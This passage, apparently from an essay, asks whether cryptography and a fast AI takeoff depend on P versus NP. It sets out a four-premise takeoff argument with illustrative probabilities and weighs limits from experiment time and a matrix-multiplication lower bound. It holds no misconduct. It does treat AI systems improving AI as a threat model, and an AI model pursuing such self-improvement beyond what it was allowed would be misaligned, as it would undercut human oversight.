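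Cryptography needs more than P ≠ NP, because its problems must be hard on typical inputs, so it could fail even if P ≠ NP is true. Basu and Sabin note that AI could find shortcuts for the particular problems behind current encryption. Cryptography could also survive in practice if P = NP. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer formerly at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

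If Fortnow is right, the fourth premise of the hardness argument is false for most of the tasks people want done. His "most" is hard to measure, however, and we still lack some benefits that a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would bring. With one, we could find the smallest circuit that reproduces a set of training data, which is one ideal for machine learning. Today's methods find a network that fits the data well, with no guarantee that it is close to the smallest. We could also be certain that no better schedule or shorter proof exists, which heuristics rarely allow.

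### Does a fast takeoff need undiscovered algorithms?

Arguments for a fast takeoff often have the same structure as the sceptics' argument:

1. Much better algorithms exist for building AI.
2. AI systems will find them soon.
3. The new algorithms will be faster at the sizes that occur.
4. Shortages of data, hardware or time for experiments won't cancel the gains.

In 2026, AI systems found algorithms for 3-SAT and 3SUM that specialists had missed for decades, which is good evidence for the second premise. These results are also evidence against the third premise, at least for algorithms of this kind, because they save little or no computation at realistic input sizes.

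Doubts about P ≠ NP add little here too. With illustrative probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4 for the four premises, the product is 7.6%. If P = NP, better algorithms certainly exist, so the first premise has probability 1. Raising the chance of P = NP from 1% to 20% raises the first premise's probability only from 0.901 to 0.92, and the product from 7.6% to 7.7%. Doubling the third premise's probability to 0.6 doubles the product to 15%.

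Yudkowsky's case for concern after the Riemann proof, as thezvi quotes him, is that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. Testable problems resemble NP problems, whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly, but his claim is about learning to search well on the problems people care about, so it could be true whether or not P = NP.

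The main question is how long each test takes. Lean can check a short proof in seconds or minutes, but finding out whether a new training method produces a better large model may require training one. Suppose a search needs 10,000 attempts before it succeeds. At a minute per check, one machine finishes in a week. At a month per check, the search takes more than 800 years, unless many checks can run at once or small models can be used to predict the results. How well small experiments predict large ones is an empirical question about AI that complexity theory doesn't answer.

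Lower bounds would limit what undiscovered algorithms can do, and one from 2026 may be relevant to AI takeoff because neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the schoolbook method uses 10^12 multiplications. If OpenAI's November lower bound is right, no algebraic method can use fewer than 5 × 10^8. Better algorithms could then reduce the number of multiplications at that size by a factor of at most 2,000, and the practical speedup would probably be far smaller because moving data also takes time. The limit applies only to matrix multiplication, so a training method that needed fewer or smaller matrices could still reduce computation further.
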